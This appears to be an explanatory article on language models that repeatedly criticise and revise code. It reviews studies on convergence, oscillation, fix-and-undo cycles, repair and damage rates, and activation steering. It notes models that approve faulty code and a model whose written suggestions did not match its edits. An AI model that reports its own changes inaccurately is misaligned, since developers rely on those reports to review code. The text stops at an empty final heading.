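# Does code get better, worse or just different when a language model keeps criticising and revising it?

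## What is a critique-and-revise loop, and what could it do to code?

In a critique-and-revise loop, a large language model criticises a piece of code, a model rewrites the code in response, and the process repeats on the result. One critique followed by one revision is a round. The critic is the model, or the particular call to a model, that identifies faults in the code, and it is very often the same model that wrote the code. The loop is based on ordinary code review, in which a colleague reads a change, asks for amendments and reads it again before it is merged. A machine can easily repeat that exchange a hundred times. The effect of this repetition on the code has to be tested, because a critic can miss a fault, report one that isn't there (a false alarm) or propose a fix that breaks something else.

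Machine review of machine-written code is already common. In 2026 LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. 47% said that AI agents in their organisations review code which those same agents wrote (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…*, VentureBeat). A separate 2026 LeadDev report put the use of AI review tools in general at 28% of respondents, up from 17% in 2025. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the first survey and has a commercial interest in findings such as the 45% who called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. The 47% figure doesn't show how many rounds of review the agents run, and 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Only 22% said that their organisations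 track the defects that reach production, so most of the others would probably struggle to notice if repeated machine review made their code worse.

### One round on a short function

The usual reference point for such loops is a method from 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, illustrate it with a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def sum(n):
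    res = 0
    for i in range(n+1):
        res += i
    return res
```

The first call to the model contains this code and a request for criticism. In the version of the method that aims at speed, the prompt also contains a few worked examples, in which the line "Why is this code slow?" follows a program and an explanation follows the line. For the function above, the critique is that the loop is a brute-force approach and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would do better. Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to be "actionable" and "specific", i.e. to propose a concrete step and to point at a concrete place in the code, and this critique does both. A second call contains the code and the critique, and the model returns a revision:

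```python
def sum_faster(n):
    return (n*(n+1))//2
```

The next round begins with the same request for criticism, now attached to the two-line version. The model may answer that nothing remains to fix, or it may propose a comment, a check on the type of n or yet another name. Its answer depends a lot on how the request is worded. The Self-Refine prompt for readability asks for "one suggestion to improve readability" every time, and doesn't offer the option of saying that the code is fine. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) used a more neutral request for its small-edit experiments: the program "may or may not contain bugs", and the model can reply "None".

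The revision has a side effect not covered in the critique. For n = −3, the old loop never runs and the function returns 0, while the formula gives 3. If some caller passes negative numbers and relies on the 0, the revision has broken working code. A critic that receives only the new version in round two cannot compare it with the old behaviour.

### What Self-Refine claimed for code

Madaan and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks, with one model writing, criticising and revising the output over at most four rounds. They reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. Only two of the tasks involved code: making Python programs faster and making them more readable.

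| Model | Programs made faster, without loop | Programs made faster, with loop | Well-named variables, without loop | Well-named variables, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.8% | 23.0% | 37.4% | 51.3% |
| ChatGPT | 23.9% | 27.5% | 27.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 | 27.3% | 36.0% | 27.4% | 56.2% |

The table's speed results deserve more trust than its readability results. An automated metric from earlier work scored the speed task. GPT-4 scored readability by estimating what share of the variables had names that suited their context, so in the bottom row the same model revised the code and graded it. Madaan and colleagues list readability among the tasks for which they planned blind comparisons by human judges, but the human preferences they report cover dialogue, acronyms and the rewriting of reviews. The readability measure is also narrow, since a model that only renamed the variables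 would score well on it.

In a further experiment, an older model (text-davinci-003) revised 300 competition programs for readability over five rounds. The share of meaningful names, the number of comments per line and the number of functions all rose. On a sample of 60 programs, human editors' versions averaged 0.70 functions and the loop's averaged 1.33 or 1.41, depending on the sampling setting. Madaan and colleagues treat this as a success. It could equally mean that the loop splits code up more than people think necessary, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

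Most of the gain in speed came in the first round, when the share of programs made faster, averaged over the three models, rose from 22.0% to 27.0%. Later rounds raised it to 27.9% and then 28.8%. The content of the critique made little measurable difference. ChatGPT reached 27.5% with specific feedback, 26.0% with a generic instruction to improve efficiency and 24.8% with no feedback, and these gaps are smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points on its score. Madaan and colleagues inspected 35 failures from the speed task and a mathematics task and traced nearly all of them to the critique, which put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser mishandled good advice in only 6%. All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but it is still useful to check how many failures come from the critic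 and how many from the reviser.

### Choices that change the outcome

Loops that follow the outline above can behave quite differently, depending partly on which model criticises the code. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again during review, while a second model might not. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* recounts earlier experiments with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which self-repair brought only modest gains because the models gave poor feedback on their own code. The largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's drafts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviewers on errors planted by the experimenters. One review by the same model plus one by another model caught 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. However, a lightweight second model had no advantage over same-model review.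 These figures measure only how many errors the reviewers caught, not whether the errors were then repaired correctly.

Memory is another choice. In its general form, Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt, so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. Writing M for the model, x for the task, y for the successive drafts, fb for the feedback on each and ‖ for joining texts together, Madaan and colleagues define the next draft as

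y<sub>t+1</sub> = M(p<sub>refine</sub> ‖ x ‖ y<sub>0</sub> ‖ fb<sub>0</sub> ‖ … ‖ y<sub>t</sub> ‖ fb<sub>t</sub>),

where p<sub>refine</sub> is the instruction to revise. Their readability loop dropped the history and passed on only the current code and the latest suggestion. Wang-Lin and colleagues also left it out, which reduces the loop to C<sub>n+1</sub> = f(C<sub>n</sub>): the next version of the code depends on the current version and on nothing else. If the model always picks the likeliest next word (greedy decoding), f gives the same output for the same input, and a version that comes back once will keep coming back for ever. With random sampling the successor can vary, but its probabilities still depend on the current version alone. Loops without memory are no laboratory curiosity. They arise when a user accepts changes blindly, when the history outgrows the length of text a model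 can take in, or when one agent hands the code to another.

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) likewise sent GPT-5.1 each version without the earlier ones, for five rounds. Their loop also differs from Self-Refine in having no written critique. Each round uses a single instruction, "Refactor this code for improved readability" (refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does), so any fault-finding happens during the rewrite.

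The size of the permitted edit also matters. In whole-file rewriting, the model outputs the complete program each time. In search/replace editing, it quotes the lines it wants to change and supplies new ones, which ordinary software swaps in. Wang-Lin and colleagues compared the two and limited the small edits to the single most important bug per round. A repair that needs changes in two places then has to pass through a half-finished version, and they suggest that whole-file rewriting may help a model keep the program's logic consistent. Small edits also make it harder to interpret a round that leaves the code unchanged. The critic may have approved the code by reporting no bugs, or the edit may have had no effect because the replacement was identical to the original or the quoted lines were not in the file.

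Finally, loops differ in whether they receive an external signal, meaning evidence about the code that doesn't come from a model's opinion, such as a compiler error or a failing test. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes the common pattern in programming tools: generate a solution, validate it, feed the errors back for repair, and cap the number of attempts. Self-Refine gives a hint of how much such a signal helps. On school mathematics problems, which the models solved by writing short Python programs, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and the loop left GPT-3.5 unchanged at 64.1% correct. When the experimenters used the known answer to decide whether a revision was necessary, GPT-3.5 rose to 68.9%. GPT-4, already at 92.9%, gained less than a point. Real projects have no answer key, and tests are a partial substitute. For example, a test suite that tries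 `sum` only on positive numbers would pass the faulty formula.

### What "better" can mean

A revision can improve some qualities of code while making others worse. Correctness means that the code does what its specification requires. Experimenters usually approximate it with hidden tests, which the revising model never receives. Wang-Lin and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes all of them within a time limit. Security means that the code resists deliberate misuse. A program can return the right answer to every ordinary input and still let an attacker run commands through a malicious one, so passing tests is weak evidence of security.

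Readability is how easily a person can understand the code. Madaan and colleagues call it "orthogonal" to correctness, and it is much harder to measure than correctness. Peitek and colleagues tracked names, comments and structure in detail, but acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the resulting code was more readable. Maintainability is how easily the code can be changed later. It depends partly on readability, but also on how much a change in one place forces changes elsewhere, which may not be visible in a single function. Size is the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret, because extra lines may help the reader, as when a long function is split, or add nothing useful, as with a redundant check.

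### Convergence, oscillation and drift

A loop converges when its changes shrink from round to round until the code, or a measure of its quality, stays about the same. In the strictest case, it reaches a fixed point, a version that the loop returns unchanged. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), which studies repeated revision of scientific abstracts, treats exact fixed points as too strict a standard for prose and uses a "soft fixed-point region" instead. The choice of standard matters for code too, because a loop may keep adjusting comments while leaving the logic unchanged.

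A loop oscillates when it returns to earlier versions of the code or reverses earlier changes; an exact repeat is a cycle. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes oscillation as code that alternates between a small number of variants. Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss this pattern. If round two undoes everything round one did, the comparison shows two moderate changes, but not that the code is back at its starting point. Peitek and colleagues therefore compared every version with all of its predecessors.

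Drift is a steady shift of some quality in one direction that nobody asked for. A loop told to fix bugs might add one more input check each round, each reasonable on its own, until the checks outnumber the lines that carry out the program's task. One quality can drift while another stays stable, so it makes sense to ask which qualities are converging in any loop. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives an example from outside programming. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own prompt, and the length settled at 200 to 300 words. About 30% of the distinct words were still new in each round, so measuring length alone would wrongly suggest that the prompt had stopped changing.

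A program's text can also stop changing while the program is still wrong, or keep changing without affecting what the program does. Suppose the model finds nothing wrong with `sum_faster` in any critique after the first. The text has then reached a fixed point, and the function stays wrong for negative numbers. If the loop had instead kept the original function and renamed its variable `res` to `total`, then to `result`, then back to `total`, without end, the text would never settle, but every version would return the same number.

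Experiments have produced both kinds of outcome. In the study by Peitek and colleagues, GPT-5.1's edits became smaller over five rounds, while the share of unit tests that the code passed fell by less than one per cent per round. The model did not receive the tests. Wang-Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite competition programs in C++, with no tests and no history, and found cycles in which the versions were all correct, all wrong, or a mix of the two. When a loop alternates between a correct version and a wrong one, whether the user ends up with a working program depends on whether the loop stops after an odd or an even number of rounds.

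## Does the code stop changing after a few rounds?

The edits usually become small within two or three rounds, but they don't always stop. How much they shrink depends on the model and the wording of the request. In the largest experiment on this question for code, by Peitek and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rewrote Java files for readability without writing a critique first. Experiments on prose have run for more rounds and help separate the model's own tendencies from the effects of the prompt.

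### How the experiment measured change

The 230 files came from The Algorithms, a public collection of textbook algorithms with a fairly consistent style. Each file had 50 to 200 lines, at least half of them code. Peitek and colleagues kept each original and made two worse copies, one with all names and comments replaced by meaningless ones and one with the comments deleted. GPT-5.1 then revised all three versions for five rounds under each of three prompts, which produced 10,350 programs. The first prompt was the general request for readability. The second added "especially with respect to identifier naming" (identifiers are the names of variables, methods and classes), and the third added the same phrase about comments. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

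To compare two versions, their software pairs each removed line with the new line most similar to it. It then classifies each pair as a rename, a change of formatting or order, a change to a comment, a change to the code proper (such as a different method call, condition, constant or operator), or a mixture. Unpaired lines count as insertions or deletions.

The pairing relies on a similarity score. Hess (2025), in *Analyzing Iterative Code Refinement*, the master's thesis from which the experiment grew, gives the formula. For lines of code that a parser can read, it is

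s = 0.2a + 0.25b + 0.5c + 0.05d,

where a compares the two lines character by character, b compares them symbol by symbol, c compares their grammatical structure and d compares any comments attached to them. Each component runs from 0 to 1. Hess tuned the weights on files for which the correct pairing was known. In one of the thesis's examples, `char[] c = s.toCharArray();` becomes `char[] sortedS = s.toCharArray();`. Only a name differs, so the pair scores about 0.95. Two lines that score below 0.6 don't count as a pair at all.

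The similarity between two versions is the average of s over the changed pairs. It ignores unchanged lines, insertions and deletions, and it cannot fall below 0.6, so it is a poor measure of whether a loop has stopped. The share of unchanged lines is better for that. The similarity score is more useful for detecting reversals.

### Where the files settled

The table shows the share of lines that each round left unchanged under the general prompt. The lower half comes from nearly the same experiment in Hess's thesis, which used 221 files and GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

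| Model and starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, meaningless names | 31% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1, no comments | 44% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, original | 54% | 86% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini, meaningless names | 40% | 71% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no comments | 51% | 83% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

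In the first round, GPT-5.1 changed more than half of the lines even in the original files, which already followed good practice. In files with meaningless names, renames alone affected 24% of the lines in the first round and 6% in the second. After that, no single type of change stood out.

But GPT-5.1 was still changing about one line in ten at round five. The share of unchanged lines was still rising, so we can't tell from five rounds whether the edits would eventually have stopped. GPT-4o-mini came much closer to stopping. Peitek and colleagues also tried a smaller version of GPT-5.1 while preparing the experiment, and had the impression that larger models are more "opinionated" and make somewhat more changes. So a stronger model doesn't necessarily settle more fully, at least on this kind of task.

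By the time the files settled, they had also grown from an average of 56 code lines to about 73 and from 3.1 methods to about 6, mostly because GPT-5.1 split methods into smaller ones. In one file, which finds the largest sum of non-adjacent elements in a list, GPT-5.1 cut comments before it added methods. In round one it removed eight of the 35 comment lines and all three inline comments (those on the same line as code). In round two the file went from two methods to four and from 42 code lines to 47.

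Across all the files that started with comments, inline comments fell from 1.3 per file to 0.2. GPT-4o-mini cut more heavily, reducing the average number of comment lines in the original files from 28.5 to 17 in the first round alone. Peitek and colleagues point out that a comment may record why the code is written the way it is or which bug a line fixes, and this information disappears with the comment. But a misleading comment is worse than none, and the counts don't separate misleading comments from useful ones.

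Since these are textbook algorithms, GPT-5.1 had probably seen many of the files in training and might have been revising them towards versions it remembered. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment on code from GitHub projects created in 2025 or later, after the model's training data ended. Only 17 files from 1,000 projects met their criteria, but the pattern was similar, with large changes in the first round and small ones afterwards.

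### Prompts that kept the edits going

Renaming continued through all five rounds when the prompt emphasised names. The next table gives the average share of lines that GPT-5.1 renamed per round.

| Starting version | General prompt | Prompt about naming | Prompt about comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9% | 20.5% | 3.1% |
| Meaningless names | 8.3% | 25.6% | 6.4% |
| No comments | 7.9% | 30.5% | 4.1% |

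These percentages count every line in which a renamed variable appears, so renaming one variable used on ten lines counts as ten changes. The files without comments also started shorter, averaging 72 lines against 101 for the originals. If the lengths stayed near those averages, a 30.5% change in the shorter files and a 20.5% change in the originals would both be roughly 21 lines. The naming prompt still had a clear effect. It also kept the model from restructuring the code, as the number of methods and code lines stayed fairly stable.

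The prompt about comments had a different effect. The amount of change fell from round to round, but versions two rounds apart resembled each other more than neighbouring versions did, especially for the two damaged copies. This suggests that GPT-5.1 was partly undoing its previous edits, as in the bug-fixing cycles that Wang-Lin and colleagues found.

With GPT-4o-mini, the two prompts had the opposite effects. Hess found the alternation under the naming prompt, where version five was more similar to version three (0.96) than to version four (0.94). Under the comments prompt, the similarity reached 1.0 for two of the three starting versions. In their conclusion, Peitek and colleagues attribute back-and-forth changes to the naming prompt and faster stabilisation to the comments prompt, which fits GPT-4o-mini's similarity scores better than GPT-5.1's. For both models, the scores are averages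 over more than 200 files, and they acknowledge that such averages can hide many reversals in individual files.

A small pilot in Hess's thesis also collected written suggestions with the revised code, for four simple algorithms in three versions each. After four rounds, ChatGPT had not settled on a single best version of any algorithm, and its suggestions didn't always match its code. For a binary search, it proposed adding inline comments in round one but added none. In round two, it proposed renaming the method `a` to `binarySearch`, which it had already done in round one. Twelve short programs are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the model will keep making suggestions as long as it is asked for them.

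### Whether the programs still worked

The Algorithms has usable unit tests for 154 of the 230 files, and Peitek and colleagues ran these on the revised versions. GPT-5.1 had renamed many of the methods that the tests call, so the researchers wrote a program to map the new names back to the old ones. They then checked the failing tests by hand and did not count superficial differences as failures, such as new wording in an error message or a method that returned a `List` where the test expected an `ArrayList`.

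After this correction, 1,070 of 59,489 test runs (1.8%) failed. These include a few failures in the unmodified original programs, which the researchers blame on their own set-up. Results declined slightly from round to round, typically because a revision broke an edge case, such as empty input, while the rest of the program still worked. Later rounds occasionally fixed these errors.

The share of failed tests probably understates the share of damaged programs, because a program with one broken edge case still passes most of its tests, and some edge cases have no test. A new fault is likely to stay once the model is leaving nine lines in ten unchanged, whereas a fault from round one has several chances of being removed by later rewrites.

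### Does the model aim at an ideal version?

Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has an internalised understanding of an "optimally readable" version of the code. Their best evidence is that the three starting versions, one stripped of meaningful names and another of comments, ended up with nearly the same number of code lines and methods, which would be unlikely if the changes were arbitrary.

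The similarity scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they first appear. Before round one, the original files and the copies without comments had a similarity of 0.98, which fell to about 0.87 after five rounds. The other two pairs of versions started at 0.85 and also ended at about 0.87. Peitek and colleagues interpret this as convergence towards a shared form, but the three scores converged because one pair moved apart while the other two moved barely closer. The score ignores identical lines, so it can't settle the question alone. The share of lines that the three final versions have in common would be a better test. Still, if the model were revising each file towards a single ideal version, the three copies should have become more clearly alike than this.

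The end point also varied with the prompt and the model. All three prompts asked for readability, but the number of methods roughly doubled under the general prompt and stayed fairly stable under the naming prompt. GPT-4o-mini settled at about 60 code lines per file and GPT-5.1 at about 73. When the prompt emphasised comments, GPT-4o-mini added an average of more than eight inline comments to files that had none, while GPT-5.1 still used few. These differences seem to reflect each model's usual style, and the two styles can't both be optimal.

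GPT-5.1 also kept changing its own output. For the original files under the general prompt, the similarity between successive versions rose only from 0.86 to 0.90 and never reached 1. Peitek and colleagues call this a tendency towards over-refactoring. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it doesn't include the option of leaving the code unchanged.

Most importantly, no programmer judged whether the settled code was easier to read, so settling shows only what the model prefers. Other work gives some reason to doubt that readability improves. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026) tested single refactorings of Python classes by GPT-4o. They generally preserved behaviour and reduced the number of code smells (patterns that often signal poor design), but measured readability tended to get worse. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues compared the refactorings that AI agents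 choose with those human developers had made in the same projects. Given only a general area to work on, GPT-5.2 reached 7.9% alignment with the human choices, and a separate planning stage raised this to 15.1%. Different choices can be equally good, so low alignment doesn't prove the refactoring was bad, but it does mean we can't assume a human team would have chosen the model's stable version.

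### Ten rounds on scientific abstracts

In July 2026, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* reported revisions that came much closer to stopping completely. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference for ten rounds, seeing only the title and the current version. The paper measured change as the edit distance (the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next) divided by the length of the longer version. An abstract reached a "soft fixed point" when, in each of two successive rounds, this measure was below 0.02 and the word count changed by less than 3%.

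Every abstract met this standard, after 1.4 rounds on average at temperature zero and 2.4 at the default temperature. At temperature zero, every abstract also went through at least one round without any change at all, on average after 2.6 rounds. The decline at the default temperature closely followed the curve

Δ<sub>t</sub> ≈ 0.0585e<sup>−0.923t</sup> + 0.0070,

where Δ<sub>t</sub> is the average edit distance in round t, counting from zero. Each round removed about 60% of the remaining gap between the edits and a floor of 0.7% of the text. The paper calls this process "textual relaxation", by analogy with a physical system that returns to equilibrium.

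One round without edits is weak evidence that a loop has finished. At temperature zero, 8% of the abstracts changed again in the tenth round, although all of them had gone through at least one round unchanged by then. This would be impossible if the model always gave the same output for the same input, so temperature zero evidently did not remove all the randomness. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts had at least one unchanged round, but only 56% were unchanged in the last round.

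The prompt contributed a lot to this stability by instructing GPT-5.5 to keep any sentence that was already optimal, revise only to improve the text and avoid swapping synonyms. The abstracts were also already polished, and the first round changed only about 6% of the text. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the final one every time. It gave all ten final versions full marks for clarity, conciseness and style, but this is one model's opinion of another model's writing.

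Prose can keep changing when a model isn't given the option to leave it alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models, including GPT-4o, paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds. The outputs fell into two alternating groups, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between models or prompts, and it also appeared when they asked for polishing instead of paraphrasing. They argue that this happens because the tasks are reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Renaming a variable is also reversible, which may be why requests about names tend to keep a code revision loop going.

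### One outside check

Neither of these prose experiments gave the model new information as it revised. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested the effect of adding some. Three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) revised their own answers for ten rounds on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the 144 runs, the models had only their previous answer and an instruction to improve it without adding new information. In the other half, they received one piece of outside information in round three, such as a calculation, a looked-up fact or the result of running the code, and then continued as before.

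Without the check, the average edit distance fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku but only 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the arithmetic and code tasks, accuracy stayed level or declined slightly. Wrong answers tended to become tidier but stay wrong. With the check, the edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 just before round three to 0.190 just after it, and the answers kept changing in later rounds.

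DeVilling concludes that self-criticism without outside evidence leads to a standstill, and that even one check can break it. The accuracy finding supports the first claim better than the edit distances do. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked runs met DeVilling's main criterion for a plateau, so most slowed down without stopping. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the 28% measures how much the models rewrote, not whether their changes were correct. A check adds new text to the prompt, which would cause some extra editing even if the model made no good use of it. A comparison with irrelevant text in round three would have helped. The sample is also small for our purposes, since only 18 unchecked runs across all three models were on code. In a shorter account, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling notes that the experiment left out the larger models of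 the time and doesn't show that models are unable to correct themselves.

### What carries over to code

Both Java files and conference abstracts change a lot in the first rounds and then much less, with older and newer models alike. The abstracts eventually stopped changing completely, but code may not, because GPT-5.5 was explicitly allowed to leave the abstracts unchanged, while GPT-5.1 had no such permission when revising code. A next experiment could add that permission to the readability prompt and test whether the last tenth of the lines stops changing.

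The numbers for code and prose are not comparable. Peitek and colleagues count changed lines, so a line counts as changed even if only one character is different, while the prose experiments count changed characters. A change to ten per cent of lines in round five could be a very small edit if measured in characters, as in the study of abstracts.

The soft fixed point is also riskier for code than for prose. In a Java file of 3,500 characters, a threshold of 0.02 allows almost 70 characters to change in a round that still counts as settled. Changing `<` to `<=` adds one character and can make a loop run once too often, while renaming a variable throughout the file may change hundreds of characters without changing the program's behaviour. A small edit distance shows that the model has nearly stopped rewriting the code, but we have to run the program to find out whether the last edits affected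 what it does.

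## Why do some loops make and undo the same change?

A loop makes and undoes the same change when the critic finds fault with each of two versions of the code and proposes the other as the fix. In the bug-fixing study by Wang-Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this to one line of a C++ program that measures the domain part of an address. It replaced `q *= l - k + 1;` with `q *= l - k;` in one round and put the `+ 1` back in the next. The model saw only the current program each time, so nothing would have stopped it from repeating the two edits.

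Both critiques are about where the variable `l` stops. In one round the model argued that `l` stops on the last letter of the domain, which would require the extra 1, and in the other that it stops before the last letter. In the example as printed, each edit does the opposite of its own critique. The model removed the 1 in the round where it argued for `l - k + 1`. The length depends just as much on where `k` points, which the model didn't mention in either critique.

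### The loop as a map

With greedy decoding and no memory of earlier versions, a given program always leads to the same next program, so once a program recurs, the loop repeats the same sequence forever. If version 7 is identical to version 4, for example, version 8 will be identical to version 5 and version 9 to version 6, and the loop will keep cycling through those three programs.

Such a loop must end either in a cycle or at a fixed point. Because its output has a maximum length, the model can write only finitely many programs and must eventually repeat one. That could take a very long time, because the number of possible programs is enormous. Wang-Lin and colleagues found repeats within a practical number of rounds because the edits kept leading back to a few versions.

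In a loop that makes small edits, an unusable edit leaves the program unchanged, and the next round produces the same edit. The loop has reached a fixed point, even though the critic still reports a bug.

With random sampling, returning to an earlier version no longer forces a cycle, but the loop can still alternate between two versions for a long time. If the model turns A into B 90% of the time, and B into A just as often, the loop will take ten rounds on average to leave the pair, and it may come back later.

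### How often one round repaired or broke a program

Wang-Lin and colleagues randomly picked 20 competitive programming problems and 40 C++ submissions for each. The correct submissions had a median length of 42 lines and the incorrect ones 38. A program counted as correct if it passed the problem's hidden tests, which averaged 23 per problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, then repeatedly looked for bugs and fixed them. At temperature zero, a run stopped as soon as an earlier program reappeared. At temperature 0.7, runs could last up to 100 rounds.

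The repair rate is the chance that one round turns an incorrect program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance that one round turns a correct program into an incorrect one. In symbols, where C<sub>t</sub> is the program after t rounds,

α = P(C<sub>t+1</sub> is correct | C<sub>t</sub> is incorrect),

β = P(C<sub>t+1</sub> is incorrect | C<sub>t</sub> is correct).

| Edits | Temperature | Program at the start | Gemini, repair (α) | Gemini, damage (β) | Qwen, repair (α) | Qwen, damage (β) |
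|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small edit | 0 | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| One small edit | 0 | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| One small edit | 0.7 | Correct | 2.0% | 21.6% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| One small edit | 0.7 | Incorrect | 0.7% | 18.7% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| Whole file | 0 | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Whole file | 0 | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
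| Whole file | 0.7 | Correct | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Whole file | 0.7 | Incorrect | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The third column gives the state of the program before round one, but the rates cover every round of the run. If the program was correct at the start, every repair in that run fixed damage the loop had caused. With small edits at temperature zero, Gemini broke 29.3% of correct programs per round and repaired only 6.2% of broken ones. If the program was incorrect at the start, the damage rate covers programs the loop had just repaired. Some settings had few such programs, and Qwen's 44.0% damage rate has a standard error of almost ten percentage points.

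Repair was more likely than damage in only one of the 16 comparisons, when Gemini rewrote whole files that were incorrect at the start. For programs that were correct at the start, at temperature zero, damage was about four times as likely as repair with Gemini and six times with Qwen. Wang-Lin and colleagues describe the two rates as similar for whole-file rewriting in general, which understates the damage. The effect on a collection of programs also depends on how many are correct to begin with, since only correct programs can be damaged and only incorrect ones can be repaired.

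Runs at temperature zero ended at the first repeat, while runs at temperature 0.7 probably went on for many rounds after the program had stopped changing. Each of those extra rounds lowers both rates, so the low rates at temperature 0.7 don't show that random sampling is safer.

### Why small edits cycle more

At temperature zero, every run ended in a cycle, a fixed point or a breakdown in the model's output. The critic had no further objections at only some of the fixed points. In one run, Gemini objected that a `break` statement ended a loop too early, quoted the lines around it and then gave those same lines, unchanged, as the replacement. The breakdowns were mostly repetition. Gemini repeatedly wrote the same sentence about a faulty loop condition, or filled a rewritten file with comments in which it argued about the purpose of the original calculation.

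Loops limited to one small edit per round ended in cycles much more often than loops that rewrote the whole file. They also had longer cycles, took more rounds to settle, and broke down more often. Wang-Lin and colleagues suspect that the model has learned only one correct way to write a given program. It would write that version if it could rewrite the whole file, but if it has to make small edits to somebody else's solution, it may mistake an unfamiliar method for a bug.

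A one-edit limit can also favour undoing a change over completing it. Imagine a program that numbers its items from 1 and subtracts 1 in three places where it looks them up. The critic changes the line that assigns the numbers so that they start from 0, which makes all three subtractions wrong. Removing them would take three more rounds, but restoring the original line would take only one, so a model with no record of the first edit may well choose the shorter repair. The next round then starts from the original program, and the critic flags the numbering again. A whole-file rewrite could have changed all four places at once.

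The small-edit prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning before the edit, which the whole-file prompt did not. To check whether this caused the cycles, the researchers ran whole-file rewriting with the same reasoning step, and they still attribute the difference to the small edits. But their small-edit loop always combined the search/replace format with the limit of one bug per round, so we can't tell which matters more. A loop that allowed several search/replace edits per round would separate their effects.

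### A direction for "buggy code" inside Qwen

The researchers could also make Qwen more or less inclined to find bugs by changing its internal state. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, its activations. Wang-Lin and colleagues asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug and had it answer with a single letter, Y or N. They collected the programs for which it gave Y a probability above 90% and those for which it gave N a probability above 90%. For each layer l, they then subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first:

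v<sub>l</sub> = mean of h<sub>l</sub>(C) over the "buggy" programs − mean of h<sub>l</sub>(C) over the "bug-free" programs,

where h<sub>l</sub>(C) stands for the activations at the end of the prompt that contains program C. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and a program's position along it shows how buggy the program seems to Qwen. From about layer 19, this position separated the two groups almost perfectly.

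That might simply be because the late layers are preparing to output the letter Y. The researchers compared the direction with the one that makes Qwen write Y instead of N, and in layers 19 to 22 the two directions were no more alike than random ones would be. They also used the layer 22 direction on a task without a yes-or-no answer, in which Qwen counted different kinds of issue in a program.

They then used a technique called steering, adding a multiple of the direction to Qwen's activations while it was fixing bugs. Steering away from "buggy" stopped the loop completely. Every correct program stayed correct, and no incorrect program got fixed. Steering towards "buggy" made the runs only slightly longer, because Qwen began to quote code that didn't exist and its edits failed.

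Steering changed how Qwen judged two tiny programs. The first correctly prints "Hello, World!". Under strong positive steering, Qwen's output described the program as correct but also reported a bug, a "deprecated namespace". The second prints "Hello, Word!". Qwen normally corrects the typo, but under strong negative steering it responded that the text was right.

So the direction controls how readily Qwen edits, not how well it tells good code from bad. This makes sense because the researchers constructed it by sorting the programs by Qwen's opinion rather than by the test results. Turning it down would prevent cycles, but it would also prevent the repairs.

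### What the model didn't know

The prompts contained only a C++ program, not the problem it was meant to solve, so the model had to guess the program's purpose before it could look for mistakes. No tests ran inside the loop either. Even an expert might then be unable to say whether `l - k` or `l - k + 1` is right, and an incorrect solution to an unknown problem is very hard to repair. The damage rates are more informative than the failed repairs, because the model could always have answered that it found no bugs.

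These results come from two small models, both well behind current ones, and from single-file programs of at most 189 lines. Wang-Lin and colleagues call for tests with larger models, explicit goals and multi-file projects. The percentages probably don't apply to a modern coding agent with a specification and a test suite. The argument about maps still holds for any deterministic loop without memory, however good the model is. A better model should end at a fixed point more often, though.

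### Goals that conflict

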